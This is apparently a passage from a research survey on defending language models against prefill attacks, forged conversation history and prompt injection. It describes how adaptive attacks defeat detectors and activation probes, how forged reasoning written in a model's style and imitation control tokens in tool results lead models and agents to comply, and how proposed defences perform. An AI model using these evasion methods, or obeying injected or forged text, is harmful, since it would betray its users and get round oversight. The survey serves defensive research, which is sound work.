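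Perplexity filters do badly even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested one on documents that an attacker plants where a model will retrieve them. Its AUROC was 0.548, close to chance, on one collection and 0.760 on another. On a collection of financial texts it was 0.197, because the attack documents were more fluent than the genuine ones. Reversing the filter for that collection would have blocked the most readable legitimate documents. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) expects a perplexity filter to catch only attacks that people cannot read, and warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

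Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested attacks designed to evade the detector. They hid instructions in tool results that two small agents read, then used search programs to add text meant to make the agent obey and the detector report nothing. A classifier trained to spot such instructions had caught 61% of the original attacks. With the added text, it caught 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. A language model asked to answer yes or no to whether the text contained an attack had caught 34% of the original attacks on one agent and 72% on the other, but caught none with the added text. This second method closely resembles asking a model whether someone tampered with its reply.

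Against a perplexity filter, the researchers used a search that produces readable text, and the filter flagged 1% of the results. They tested eight defences in all, and the adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one. On one of the agents, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence, so the search made the attacks more effective as well as harder to detect. The attackers had full access to the agent and the detector, which is realistic for open-weight models but not for most hosted ones. The researchers also set the perplexity threshold high enough to pass every original attack, so a stricter filter might have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

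Attackers with less access also succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four were classifiers that screen text for attacks. A search program that received each classifier's verdict and confidence score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Withholding the score may not be enough to protect a classifier. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also got past every defence they faced. On a subset of the tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every task. Many of the successful texts looked so ordinary that a classifier could not have flagged them without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

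The same study suggests that keeping a recognition test's wording secret helps only a little. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different, hidden task. If the model still takes the same actions, they must come from the text it read, so MELON raises an alarm. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing about the hidden task, and 95% of the time once it knew how the defence worked.

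Detectors that read a model's activations are harder to observe from outside but have the same weakness against someone with access to them. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked HiddenDetect, which compares the activations at the end of a prompt with a direction that represents refusal, by searching for jailbreaks that also moved the activations away from that direction. Their attempts both jailbroke the model and escaped detection 78% of the time on Llama-2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna. Much of what looked like recognition in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments also seemed to depend on refusal, so the same kind of attack could work against a detector based on it.

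Zhang and colleagues' own detector held up much better. It compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless ones at every layer of the network and tracks how the ranking of its nearest neighbours changes. Jailbreaks tend to start out close to openly harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. The detector still caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it, the best result here for the defender. This suggests that a signal spread over the whole network is harder to fake than one at a single point. But Zhang and colleagues designed those attacks themselves. Rankings are also hard to attack with searches that rely on small, smooth improvements, so a different kind of search might evade the detector more often.

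Even with an 85% detection rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of getting at least one past the detector. Those 20 attempts would also set off about 17 alarms. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one limited layer of a defence, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attacks.

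## Injected text that the model takes for its own reasoning

So far, the attacker's text has mostly appeared under the assistant label, and the defence depended on the model noticing that it had not written that text. Models also mistake text for their own when it is correctly labelled as a user message or a tool result, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion in a paper at ICML 2026. This mistake helps attackers who cannot write anything under the assistant label.

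A model can use a passage's label and its voice as evidence of where the passage came from. The label is the role that the control tokens give the passage, and it depends only on the passage's position in the conversation. The voice is how the passage sounds, including its vocabulary, sentence structure and any claims about its source. Software adds the label, so an outsider usually can't change it, but anyone can imitate a voice. In ordinary conversations both indicate the same source, so a model can do well in training by relying on either.

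### Measuring which role a model registers

A probe trained on ordinary conversations could not separate label from voice, because text labelled as reasoning also sounds like reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of web text and wrapped each one in the labels of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They trained a probe to predict the role from the activations at each token. Since the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only what the label itself does to the activations. For any token t in a new text, it then gives a reasoning score:

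reasoning score(t) = Pr(role = reasoning | hₜ)

Here hₜ stands for the model's activations at that token. The probe gives a user score, a tool score and so on in the same way.

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which included the private reasoning of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the reasoning scored 85% on average, and the user's messages and the visible answers scored 5% or less. When the researchers removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as one user message, the reasoning scored 85%, and its user score was 2%.

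The same thing happened with other roles. In 200 real conversations, the researchers relabelled users' messages as tool results, as if they had come from a web page. Across four models, the messages still had user scores of 76% to 88% and tool scores of no more than 20%. The models' own answers still had assistant scores of 85% to 98% under the tool label. For system prompts, position mattered more than the label. Unlabelled text near the start of a conversation had a system score close to 100%, while a correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

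These results show that writing text in the style of reasoning has much the same effect on the activations as labelling it as reasoning. They don't show that the information about the label is gone, since it might still be readable from another part of the activations. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. A second model reads a harmful request and some examples of the target model's reasoning, then writes a paragraph in the same style concluding that the rules allow the request. The attacker adds this paragraph to the request in an ordinary user message and sends it once, without revising it. Hiding a model's reasoning from users gave little protection, because several model families reasoned in such similar styles that one set of examples worked for most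 of them.

Without the forged reasoning, six OpenAI models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. With it, they gave harmful answers to about 60% on average. The rate was over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% for three versions of GPT-5. Three models from other developers gave harmful answers 74% to 92% of the time when the forged reasoning was included.

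The argument in the forged reasoning hardly mattered. Forgeries that gave an absurd reason for allowing the request, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. If the models had weighed the forged reasoning as a stranger's claim, the absurd versions should have done much worse. The models seem to have treated it as a conclusion they had already reached.

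The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When the second model rewrote each one in ordinary language but kept the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers also changed one stylistic feature at a time.

| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
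| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| All characteristic style removed | 20% | 10% |

Replacing a single two-word phrase cut success by 19 percentage points.

The attack also worked on agents. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. In one example, the agent first noted that it was not allowed to upload secrets, then uploaded them after reading the forgery.

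### When recognition helps the attacker

The forgeries had an average reasoning score of 79%, while the model's genuine reasoning scored 68%. This is the most damaging result for a defence based on recognition, because any threshold that accepted most of the genuine reasoning would have accepted the forgeries too. The forgeries probably scored higher because the second model had exaggerated the features that mark text as the model's own.

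The score also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by the reasoning score of the forged text, measured before the model wrote anything. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Half of these attempts used the rewritten forgeries, so part of the rise reflects the difference between the two versions.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers placed one fixed command in 212 different frames, some of which claimed the command came from the user, and ran 1,000 attacks on an agent. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the lowest user scores and 70% of the time when it had the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for which role the frame claimed. They estimate that each ten-percentage-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of success by about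 1.8.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the defence's third premise, that recognising text changes what the model does next. When a forgery lost its style, the models recognised it mainly as the user's text and mostly refused. But the same evidence undermines the fifth premise, because an attacker can easily control what the model recognises by rewriting the text. Anyone with an open-weight model can train such a probe and keep rewriting a forgery until the probe gives it a high score.

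A developer could train models to be suspicious of text that sounds like reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that this would have drawbacks if the model still couldn't tell where in its context text sits, because it would have to distrust its real reasoning too. It would spend effort checking its own conclusions and would sometimes ignore them. People who read the reasoning to find out why a model acted could then rely on it less. Leading closed models now resist most forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like theirs. If so, they are still judging text by how it sounds, and a closer imitation might get past them.

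### Fabricated earlier turns

An attacker who controls the conversation history can put invented text under a real assistant label without changing the reply in progress. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, describe a version that needs no optimization. In the invented turn, the model appears to discuss a sensitive subject, offer the restricted details, and ask whether the user wants them. The attacker then accepts the offer. They tried this on 11 harmful tasks, with up to five attempts each, and nearly every model produced restricted content, usually on the first attempt. Only the Llama 2 models refused every task. The attack also works on interfaces that reject prefills, as long as they accept earlier turns from the developer.

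The invented turn doesn't have to be very harmful. In *Response Attack* (2025), a second model rewrites the request to look harmless and writes a mildly harmful reply to it. In a short follow-up, the attacker then asks the target model to go further. Across eight models, this succeeded over 10% more often than nine other jailbreak methods. A mild reply is also closer to what the target model would normally write, so a model that recognizes injected text mainly by its harmfulness has less evidence that it didn't write this reply.

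Many people besides the program's developer can forge a conversation history. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever history the browser sent back. A visitor could invent earlier turns, including system messages, which made the chatbots three to eight times as likely to do things outside their purpose, such as writing code. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) also describes attackers who break into the database that stores the history or write to a memory that several agents share.

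Someone who can only type into a chat box can still fake earlier turns of a conversation. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes a single user message that contains an invented exchange, with text that mimics the boundaries between turns, although the whole message is actually labeled "user".

Comparing a real label with an imitation shows how much the label adds. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used a search program to write dialogues that lead up to a harmful request. They then presented the same content in different ways to four open-weight models.

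| Format | Nearly complete harmful answer | Fully detailed harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final request alone | 37.5% | 9% |
| Whole dialogue in one user message | 73.5% | 29% |
| Dialogue as separately labelled turns | 97.5% | 90% |

Most of the rise in the first column came from the content, but the labels strongly affected how detailed the answers were. The search had developed the dialogues as separate turns, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, the models gave the invented turns more weight when those turns had the assistant label, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels have almost no effect.

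A model could in principle detect invented earlier turns by recognising which text is its own, as it could with a prefill, but Claude Opus 4.5 rarely flagged them in Wang and colleagues' main test. The 40 most harmful dialogues that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed against gpt-oss-120b worked on GPT-5 70% of the time but on Claude Opus 4.7 only 17.5% of the time. The study doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 resisted because it recognised the turns as invented or just because it objected to the final request. A company that stores the conversation history itself doesn't need the model to recognise invented turns.

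### Instructions hidden in tool results

Text in a tool result can imitate the user as well as the model. *ChatInject* (2025) places an invented dialogue in a tool result and surrounds it with imitations of the control tokens that separate turns. In its tests, these imitations raised average attack success from 13.8% to 45.6%. The software that prepares a conversation normally converts typed imitations into ordinary text tokens, but the model often responds to them as if they were real control tokens.

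Newer models still have this weakness. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave agents malicious tasks both as real user requests and inside tool results written to look like user messages. The compliance rate for real requests shows how often the model would do the task for a user at all.

| Model | Task came from the user | Task came from a tool result |
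|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models followed instructions in the tool result about as often as instructions from the user. In a second test with harmless tasks, such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters, but a careful developer could filter out imitation control tokens before they reach the model.

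A large public contest found much lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable to some attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are shares of all attempts, including the many failures before a success.

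Recognising its own text would help a model only against forged reasoning in a tool result. A model that correctly concluded it had not written a forged user command could still obey it, because it doesn't write real user commands either. Text that the model did write can also mislead it. An agent often reads back its earlier notes or code, and an attacker could copy a paragraph of its real reasoning into a web page. The paragraph would match the model's own writing, but the model still should not take orders from it, because it arrived in a tool result.

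So for tool results, the useful check is where the text sits. Unlike the check for a copied prefill, this one can in principle be made perfectly reliable, because control tokens mark the text's position. But an agent may recognise an injection and still not act on it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action.

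### Making the label count for more

Edelman and colleagues point out that to find the true label, a model only has to look back to the most recent real control token and read the role that follows it, which a two-layer network could do. But training on ordinary conversations doesn't force a model to learn that rule, because guessing from the content works almost as well, as does looking for the nearest word that resembles a role name.

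Researchers tested which cues models use by asking them whether a given snippet had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by misleading content, but it was fooled by imitation control tokens around random web text. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. Voice therefore doesn't fully explain the confusion in every model, and models can also mistake forged control tokens for the real label.

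Training a model not to rely on one cue may make it rely on another. Edelman and colleagues trained a small artificial model not to rely on content, and it became vulnerable to imitation structure, which it had resisted before. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of attack had fooled completely. Training on imitation control tokens gave no protection against misleading content. Training on misleading content raised accuracy to at most 36.2% against a few kinds of imitation tokens, but gave no protection against imitations of Qwen's own format.

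Another approach builds the label into the model's design. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) feeds each role's text into the model as a separate stream instead of joining it all into one sequence. This lowered the success of injections on nearly every benchmark in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, without any training on attacks. Other researchers add a role signal to every token, or leave gaps between messages in the numbering of token positions. Edelman and colleagues note that the studies of these designs did not test imitation control tokens, so it is unclear how well the designs would resist the attacks that fool current models most.

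A company can also compare the role the model registers with the true one, which is always available to its software. Asking the model who sent each part of a tool result worked well until the attacker added an instruction to answer "tool". Gemma 4 31B then attributed almost all of the injected text to the tool, so the check raised almost no alarms. Edelman and colleagues had more success with probes trained on conversations made of random tokens. The software raises an alarm when the activations in a tool result look like those of a user message. The probes separated clean conversations almost perfectly from those with forged user messages, including forgeries that contained instructions on how to answer. The test counted only forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, which are the ones a defender most needs to catch.

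The method is less useful against injections in general, since many don't imitate another role. Gupta and Tembey adapted Ye and colleagues' probe to measure how much injected text resembled a system message, and tested it with 2,000 varied attacks against each of two newer models. The probe ranked successful attacks above harmless inputs about 80% of the time on both. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task did better, at 95% and 89%.

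A person whose agent reads a hostile web page, unlike someone jailbreaking a model at home, has good reason to leave such a detector on, so it is practical even for open-weight models. But comparing the label with the activations can't detect a fabricated assistant turn, because both indicate the assistant.

Giving the label more weight could also make forged history more persuasive, because the attacker's text would have the label the model has learned to trust. Software can also mislabel text by accident. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins could collect text from the website without separating the owner's words from customers' reviews, and most plugins did not put such text under the tool label. In their experiments, injected commands got chatbots to do unauthorized tasks 25% to 100% of the time when the software mixed up the roles, and at most 25% when it kept them apart.

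A model could be trained to require both the assistant label and its own style of writing before treating text as its own. An attacker would then have to forge both. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested instead combine label and style into a single signal, so they treat text with the wrong label as their own if it sounds enough like them.

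## What to do after an alarm, and defences that need none

When a detector flags a planted opening, the software around the model can refuse the request, discard the opening and have the model answer afresh, re-examine the request, or pass the case to a separate check. Any of these can stop an attack, but some disrupt an honest developer's work much more than others.

### Acting on an alarm

Refusing is the most disruptive response to an alarm. A developer who starts the model's reply with an opening brace to get JSON receives no data, and if the detector is good at recognising text the model did not write, this happens on every call.

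Discarding the prefilled opening undoes the attack without blocking any user. The model answers the request alone, so the chance of a harmful answer returns to what it was without a prefill. An honest developer still gets an answer, though perhaps in the wrong format. Many programs that prefill an opening brace add it back to the reply, and they would end up with two if the model started its own answer with one. The interface would therefore have to report what it had removed. Someone who wanted the model to finish a half-written reply would get a new one and pay for the first half again.

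Checking the request again after an alarm disrupts honest developers less. Kwon's probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, using activations that no prefill can change. If the request is harmless, the software can keep the flagged opening, and a developer who prefilled a brace notices at most a short delay. This fails when the attacker also disguises the request. A probe also takes little enough compute to run on every request, so it is unclear what the alarm adds.

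A separate reviewer, such as a larger model or a person, can look at everything together, including a trial continuation. This is probably the most accurate response, but the user has to wait, and customers may object to staff reading their conversations. A company can afford it only if the detector doesn't raise too many false alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

How often an alarm means an attack depends on how common attacks are. As an illustration, suppose that one request in 1,000 is a prefill attack. The detector catches 35% of attacks, about the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 flagged planted answers in Wang and colleagues' main test, and it wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are honest. The detector flags 35 of the attacks and 999 of the honest requests, so

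Pr(attack | alarm) = 35 / (35 + 999) ≈ 3.4%

A company that refused every flagged request would turn away about 29 honest requests for each attack it stopped, and 65 of the 100 attacks would still get through.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks more than catching more attacks would. If the detector caught every attack but still flagged 1% of honest requests, about 9% of its alarms would be attacks. If it flagged only 0.1% of honest requests and still caught just 35% of attacks, that share would be 26%.

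In these numbers, flagging a harmless prefill counts as an error, but a detector of foreign text is supposed to flag it. If 5% of honest requests contain a harmless prefill, a detector that is always right about who wrote the text would flag the 100 attacks and 4,995 honest requests. Only about 2% of its alarms would be attacks.

An alarm about authorship is therefore poor grounds for refusal, but it can still be useful alongside other evidence. A second test might judge only whether the request is harmful, and flag 90% of attacks and 1% of honest requests. About 8% of its alarms would be real. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, both would flag about 32 attacks and 10 honest requests, so roughly three in four of these joint alarms would be real. A company could refuse those requests, but it would need a further check for requests flagged by only one test, because more than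 two thirds of attacks would not be flagged by both.

The assumption that the two tests are independent may not hold. Qwen3-14B classified many harmful replies as not its own, but it classified irrelevant harmless passages as its own as readily as its actual replies. A recogniser like that is mostly a second test for harm, and if it also flags the same honest requests as the first test, it adds very little. A likelihood test, or a record of what the model generated, would be more independent.

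### Banning prefills and checking the history

A company that hosts a model can prevent developers from writing the start of the model's replies, so the model doesn't have to judge who wrote those words. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that prefills either model's reply returns an error, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. For JSON, they can use structured outputs, which fix the format without letting the developer choose the words. On these two models, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use that feature, so they have to check the format in their own code.

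Banning prefills can break software that relies on them. In *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a bug report on Google's developer forum, a user says that ordinary chat with Claude worked in a program but creating a file failed. Based on the error log, the file feature apparently used a prefill.

A ban also protects only the models of the company that imposes it. OpenAI doesn't offer prefills either, but DeepSeek does. And a ban on unfinished replies usually still lets attackers forge complete earlier turns, which is all they need to do for Russinovich and Salem's attack.

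Companies could close this gap by signing what their models write. The company computes a short code from the text and a secret key, returns the code with the text, and checks it when the text comes back. Someone who changed the text would need the key to produce a matching code. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also hosts Claude models. Its *Thinking encryption* describes a signature of this kind, which verifies that Claude generated a block of reasoning.

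On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's check on returned reasoning also rejects genuine reasoning that follows an edited message, and the interface drops reasoning copied from an unlinked account. But the check applies only to reasoning that someone sends back. The error message for a failed check suggests removing the reasoning, and AWS says developers can omit earlier reasoning unless they are using tools. So the check can't catch a forged history that contains no reasoning, because there is no signature to verify.

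To stop forged turns completely, a company would have to sign every assistant turn or keep the conversation on its own servers and ignore any other version. OpenAI will store conversations, but developers can still manage the history themselves. A strict rule would also prevent honest edits, such as shortening long conversations, correcting drafts and bringing in replies from other companies' models. Even the narrower check on reasoning prevents some honest edits. Anthropic expects that developers will most often have to change their code because their programs summarise older turns themselves, and it offers to make the summaries on its own servers instead.

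Even a perfect record of authorship would not stop every attack. A user can lead a model towards harmful content over several turns that the model wrote itself, and a tool result can still include forged reasoning from a web page.

### Training a model to turn back

Other defences let the planted text in but are designed to make the model refuse anyway. Qi and colleagues proposed remedying shallow alignment by training the model on examples where a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal.

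*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this training against long prefills. To make the prefills, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests and planted the first part of each answer. The full answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. After 500 planted tokens, the retrained Gemma refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original refused at most 1.3%. The training helped less as prefills got longer, and it gave no protection against AutoDAN, a program that searches for prompts written in ordinary language. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time on the retrained model and 92% on the original. So the model had learned to recover from harmful text early in an answer, but not wherever it appeared.

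Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to respond to a prefilled request as they would respond without the prefill. Let P_old be the original model and P_new the one in training. For a request x with k planted tokens, the training reduces

L = (1/k) Σₜ KL[ P_old(· | x), P_new(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁) ]

where t runs from 1 to k and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. P_old(· | x) is the original model's prediction for the first word of an ordinary reply. If that word would have begun a refusal, the new model learns to predict it at every point along the prefill. The researchers added a little ordinary training on refusals to keep the model from drifting into compliance.

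Before training, prefills raised the rate of compliance by 52 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 36 on Gemma-3-27B. After training, they didn't raise it on either model. The test used requests and prefills from a different benchmark, so the result wasn't just memorisation. But there were only 50 of them, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The set was also fixed, rather than written by an attacker trying to beat the trained model.

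Three other versions matched the models' activations instead of their predictions, and failed on their own. They compared activations at the tokens of the request. Those tokens come before the prefill, so their activations are the same with or without it, and the training had nothing to correct. One version made Gemma much worse, and prefills then raised its compliance by 80 points.

Gautam and colleagues succeeded by training what the model says next. Nguyen and colleagues had tried to train models to recognise words they did not write, using answers to a later question, but this mostly made the models easier to attack. Gautam and colleagues' training might also make a model break off after harmless prefills. Llama's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 59.4% to 58.6%, but that test doesn't involve prefills.

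A third kind of training teaches the model to check its planned answer before replying. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught models to write a short summary of the answer they would give, check it against a list of safety policies, and then write the reply. The company hides the first two steps from the user. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise what a request is asking for, but the harm becomes obvious once the model starts to answer.

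The training used about 80,000 examples, though 500 worked nearly as well. Across disguised prompts and plain harmful requests combined, 65% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were safe before training and 96% after it, according to a judge not used in training. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe summaries and safe replies, raised this to over 99%. Some of the attacks were adaptive, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt in response to the target's answers. Against PAIR, 58% of replies were safe before training, 90% after it, and over 99% with reinforcement learning.

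The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests. The extra steps made one model about a third slower on mathematics problems, but a variant that skips them for ordinary questions was almost as fast as the original.

Cao and colleagues also report that their supervised model resisted prefills better than both the original model and one with more conventional safety training. But the check is text, so an attacker who can write the start of the reply can write the check too. The attacker could plant a summary and a verdict that it is safe, or close the check immediately and start the answer. Struppek and colleagues used both approaches successfully against GPT-OSS-120B, which normally assesses a request in its reasoning. A company that controls where the reply starts can prevent this, but it could simply ban prefills instead.

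### Restoring refusal while the model writes

Some defences intervene while the model is writing, without changing its parameters. One version of *Any-Depth Alignment* gives the model another chance to refuse by inserting the tokens that open an assistant turn. This works because safety training taught the model to refuse right after those tokens, so they seem to prompt a new judgment wherever they appear. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill. With the inserted tokens, it refused more than 95%, even after a 500-token prefill.

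A second version needs no output from the model. It inserts the same tokens, reads the activations at one of them, and uses a simple classifier to decide whether the content so far is harmful. The researchers trained the classifier on ordinary and harmful conversations from other collections and used none of the test prefills. On Gemma-2-9B, each defence stopped the following shares of 500-token prefills on the four benchmarks.

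| Defence | What it takes | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% to 1.3% |
| Recovery training | Retraining the model | 47% to 61.3% |
| Inserted tokens, then a short continuation | Up to 20 extra tokens per check | 79.2% to 93.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | A separate model with 12 billion parameters | 91% to 94.9% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | An extra question and answer | 95% to 99.2% |
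| Inserted tokens, then the classifier | Access to the model's activations | 99.7% to 100% |

In the second-to-last row of results, a Gemma model did very well when asked whether its reply was harmful, whereas Gemma models did badly when Nguyen and colleagues asked whether they had meant a reply. The two tests used different models and prefills, and 500 tokens of harmful instructions are easy to identify as harmful. Still, a company that questions its model after a suspicious reply should probably ask whether the reply is harmful. This check falsely flagged 20.6% of replies on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, compared with 0.4% for the classifier. It also worked badly on models that reason at length.

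None of the prefills was designed to fool the classifier. An attacker who could see the model's activations might look for wording that keeps the harm signal low, as Zhang and colleagues did against HiddenDetect. But the checks continue as the model writes, so the attacker would have to keep the signal low at every check while still getting a useful answer.

*J-Anchor*, from November 2026, tries to keep the model's original inclination to refuse from fading. It uses a tool that translates activations inside the network into the words they make more likely later on. The researchers used this tool to score refusal by words like "sorry" and "cannot", and harm by words like "illegal" and "dangerous", then tracked both scores through prefill attacks. Both fell as the planted text got longer, but only the refusal score fell to the level of a harmless conversation, so the model still registered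 the danger after its inclination to refuse had gone.

The defence reads both scores just before the planted text starts. If they are no higher than usual for a harmless request, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal score and adds to the activations whenever they fall short:

target = ρ · max(refusal score, harm score)

correction = max(0, target − current refusal score)

The target uses the scores from before the prefill, measured in standard deviations from the average for harmless requests, and ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. The actual method splits refusal into several directions and corrects each separately. After the planted text ends, it makes corrections only if refusal drops below its original level.

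An attacker can't change the target by rewriting the prefill, because the defence sets the target before the model reads the prefill. The initial test also matters for honest users, since without it one model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%.

The researchers retested both versions of the inserted-token defence alongside their own. These are the success rates of 500-token prefills on the StrongREJECT benchmark.

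| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Inserted tokens, short continuation | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| Inserted tokens, classifier | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| *J-Anchor* | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

All three stop most attacks, so how often they refuse harmless requests matters more in choosing between them. *J-Anchor* reports that the inserted-token defences refuse far too many harmless requests on the newer models. That conclusion depends heavily on which model judges the refusals. The main results use a classifier called WildGuard, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a second judge. The figures below are the shares of XSTest's harmless requests that each judge counted as refused.

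| Defence | Gemma 4 E4B, WildGuard | Gemma 4 E4B, DeepSeek | Qwen3.5-4B, WildGuard | Qwen3.5-4B, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Inserted tokens, short continuation | 37.6% | 18.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Inserted tokens, classifier | 60.4% | 12.8% | 40.8% | 4.8% |
| *J-Anchor* | 16.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

With the second judge, the classifier version refuses slightly fewer harmless requests than the new method on both models. Also, the version that looks for a refusal in a short continuation was at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave it a broader list of refusal phrases for harmless requests than for harmful ones. So the evidence doesn't clearly favour either approach.

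The results on Gemma 4 also raise doubt about whether the correction needs the refusal directions. When the researchers corrected the model's activations in random directions instead, attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time. The refusal directions did matter on the other three models, where a good part of the attacks still worked after random corrections.

The tests against prefills used one standard short opening for every request, plus the 500-token answers. Neither was designed to beat the defence. The defence's first check, on the request, is more likely to be the weak point, since the defence does nothing unless the request looks harmful. PAIR prompts that the researchers had developed against the undefended Qwen3.5-4B got past this check 11% of the time.

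They also tried Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns and adapts to the defended model's replies. Combined with a 500-token prefill, it succeeded in 14 of 100 conversations, down from 89 without the defence. In 16 of the 100, the defence never switched on, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer. An attacker who aimed at that first test would probably do better.

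### Classifiers that judge the output

An independent classifier reads the request and the reply and decides whether the content is harmful. It can do this without identifying whether an attacker or the model wrote the opening, and planted text has no special influence on it because it isn't continuing the reply. It catches prefill attacks relatively easily when the request is plain. In the test on Gemma-2-9B, Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian caught between 91% and 99.6% of the long prefills.

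Classifiers do worse when the request is disguised. In Cao and colleagues' tests of PAIR, an attack that disguises requests, 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were safe with no defence and only 77% were safe when Llama Guard screened them. An attacker can also disguise the request to get past the classifier while planting the first words of the reply to get past the model.

Classifiers also make mistakes on harmless text. Llama Guard 4 flagged 13.2% of Gemma's answers on a general knowledge test and 6.7% on a programming test. Classifiers take time and memory too. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a guard model took almost half a second and 938 megabytes of extra memory to check a reply of 10,000 tokens. The paper's own classifier, which reuses what the main model has already computed, took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes. If the classifier runs only when the reply is complete, the user may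 already have read the harmful part.

Companies use such classifiers anyway. Anthropic runs them on Claude Fable 5.2, and developers can choose to have most declined requests rerun on an older Claude model. AWS warns customers that refusal rates on the earlier Claude Fable 5 are "materially higher than on previous Claude models". AWS says customers pay nothing if the model declines before it starts writing, but pay for the text already written if it declines partway through.

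### When the attacker runs the model

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can use any of these defences, but someone who runs the same model at home can leave out any that aren't built into its parameters. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this limit and recommends its method for models that a company runs on its own servers.

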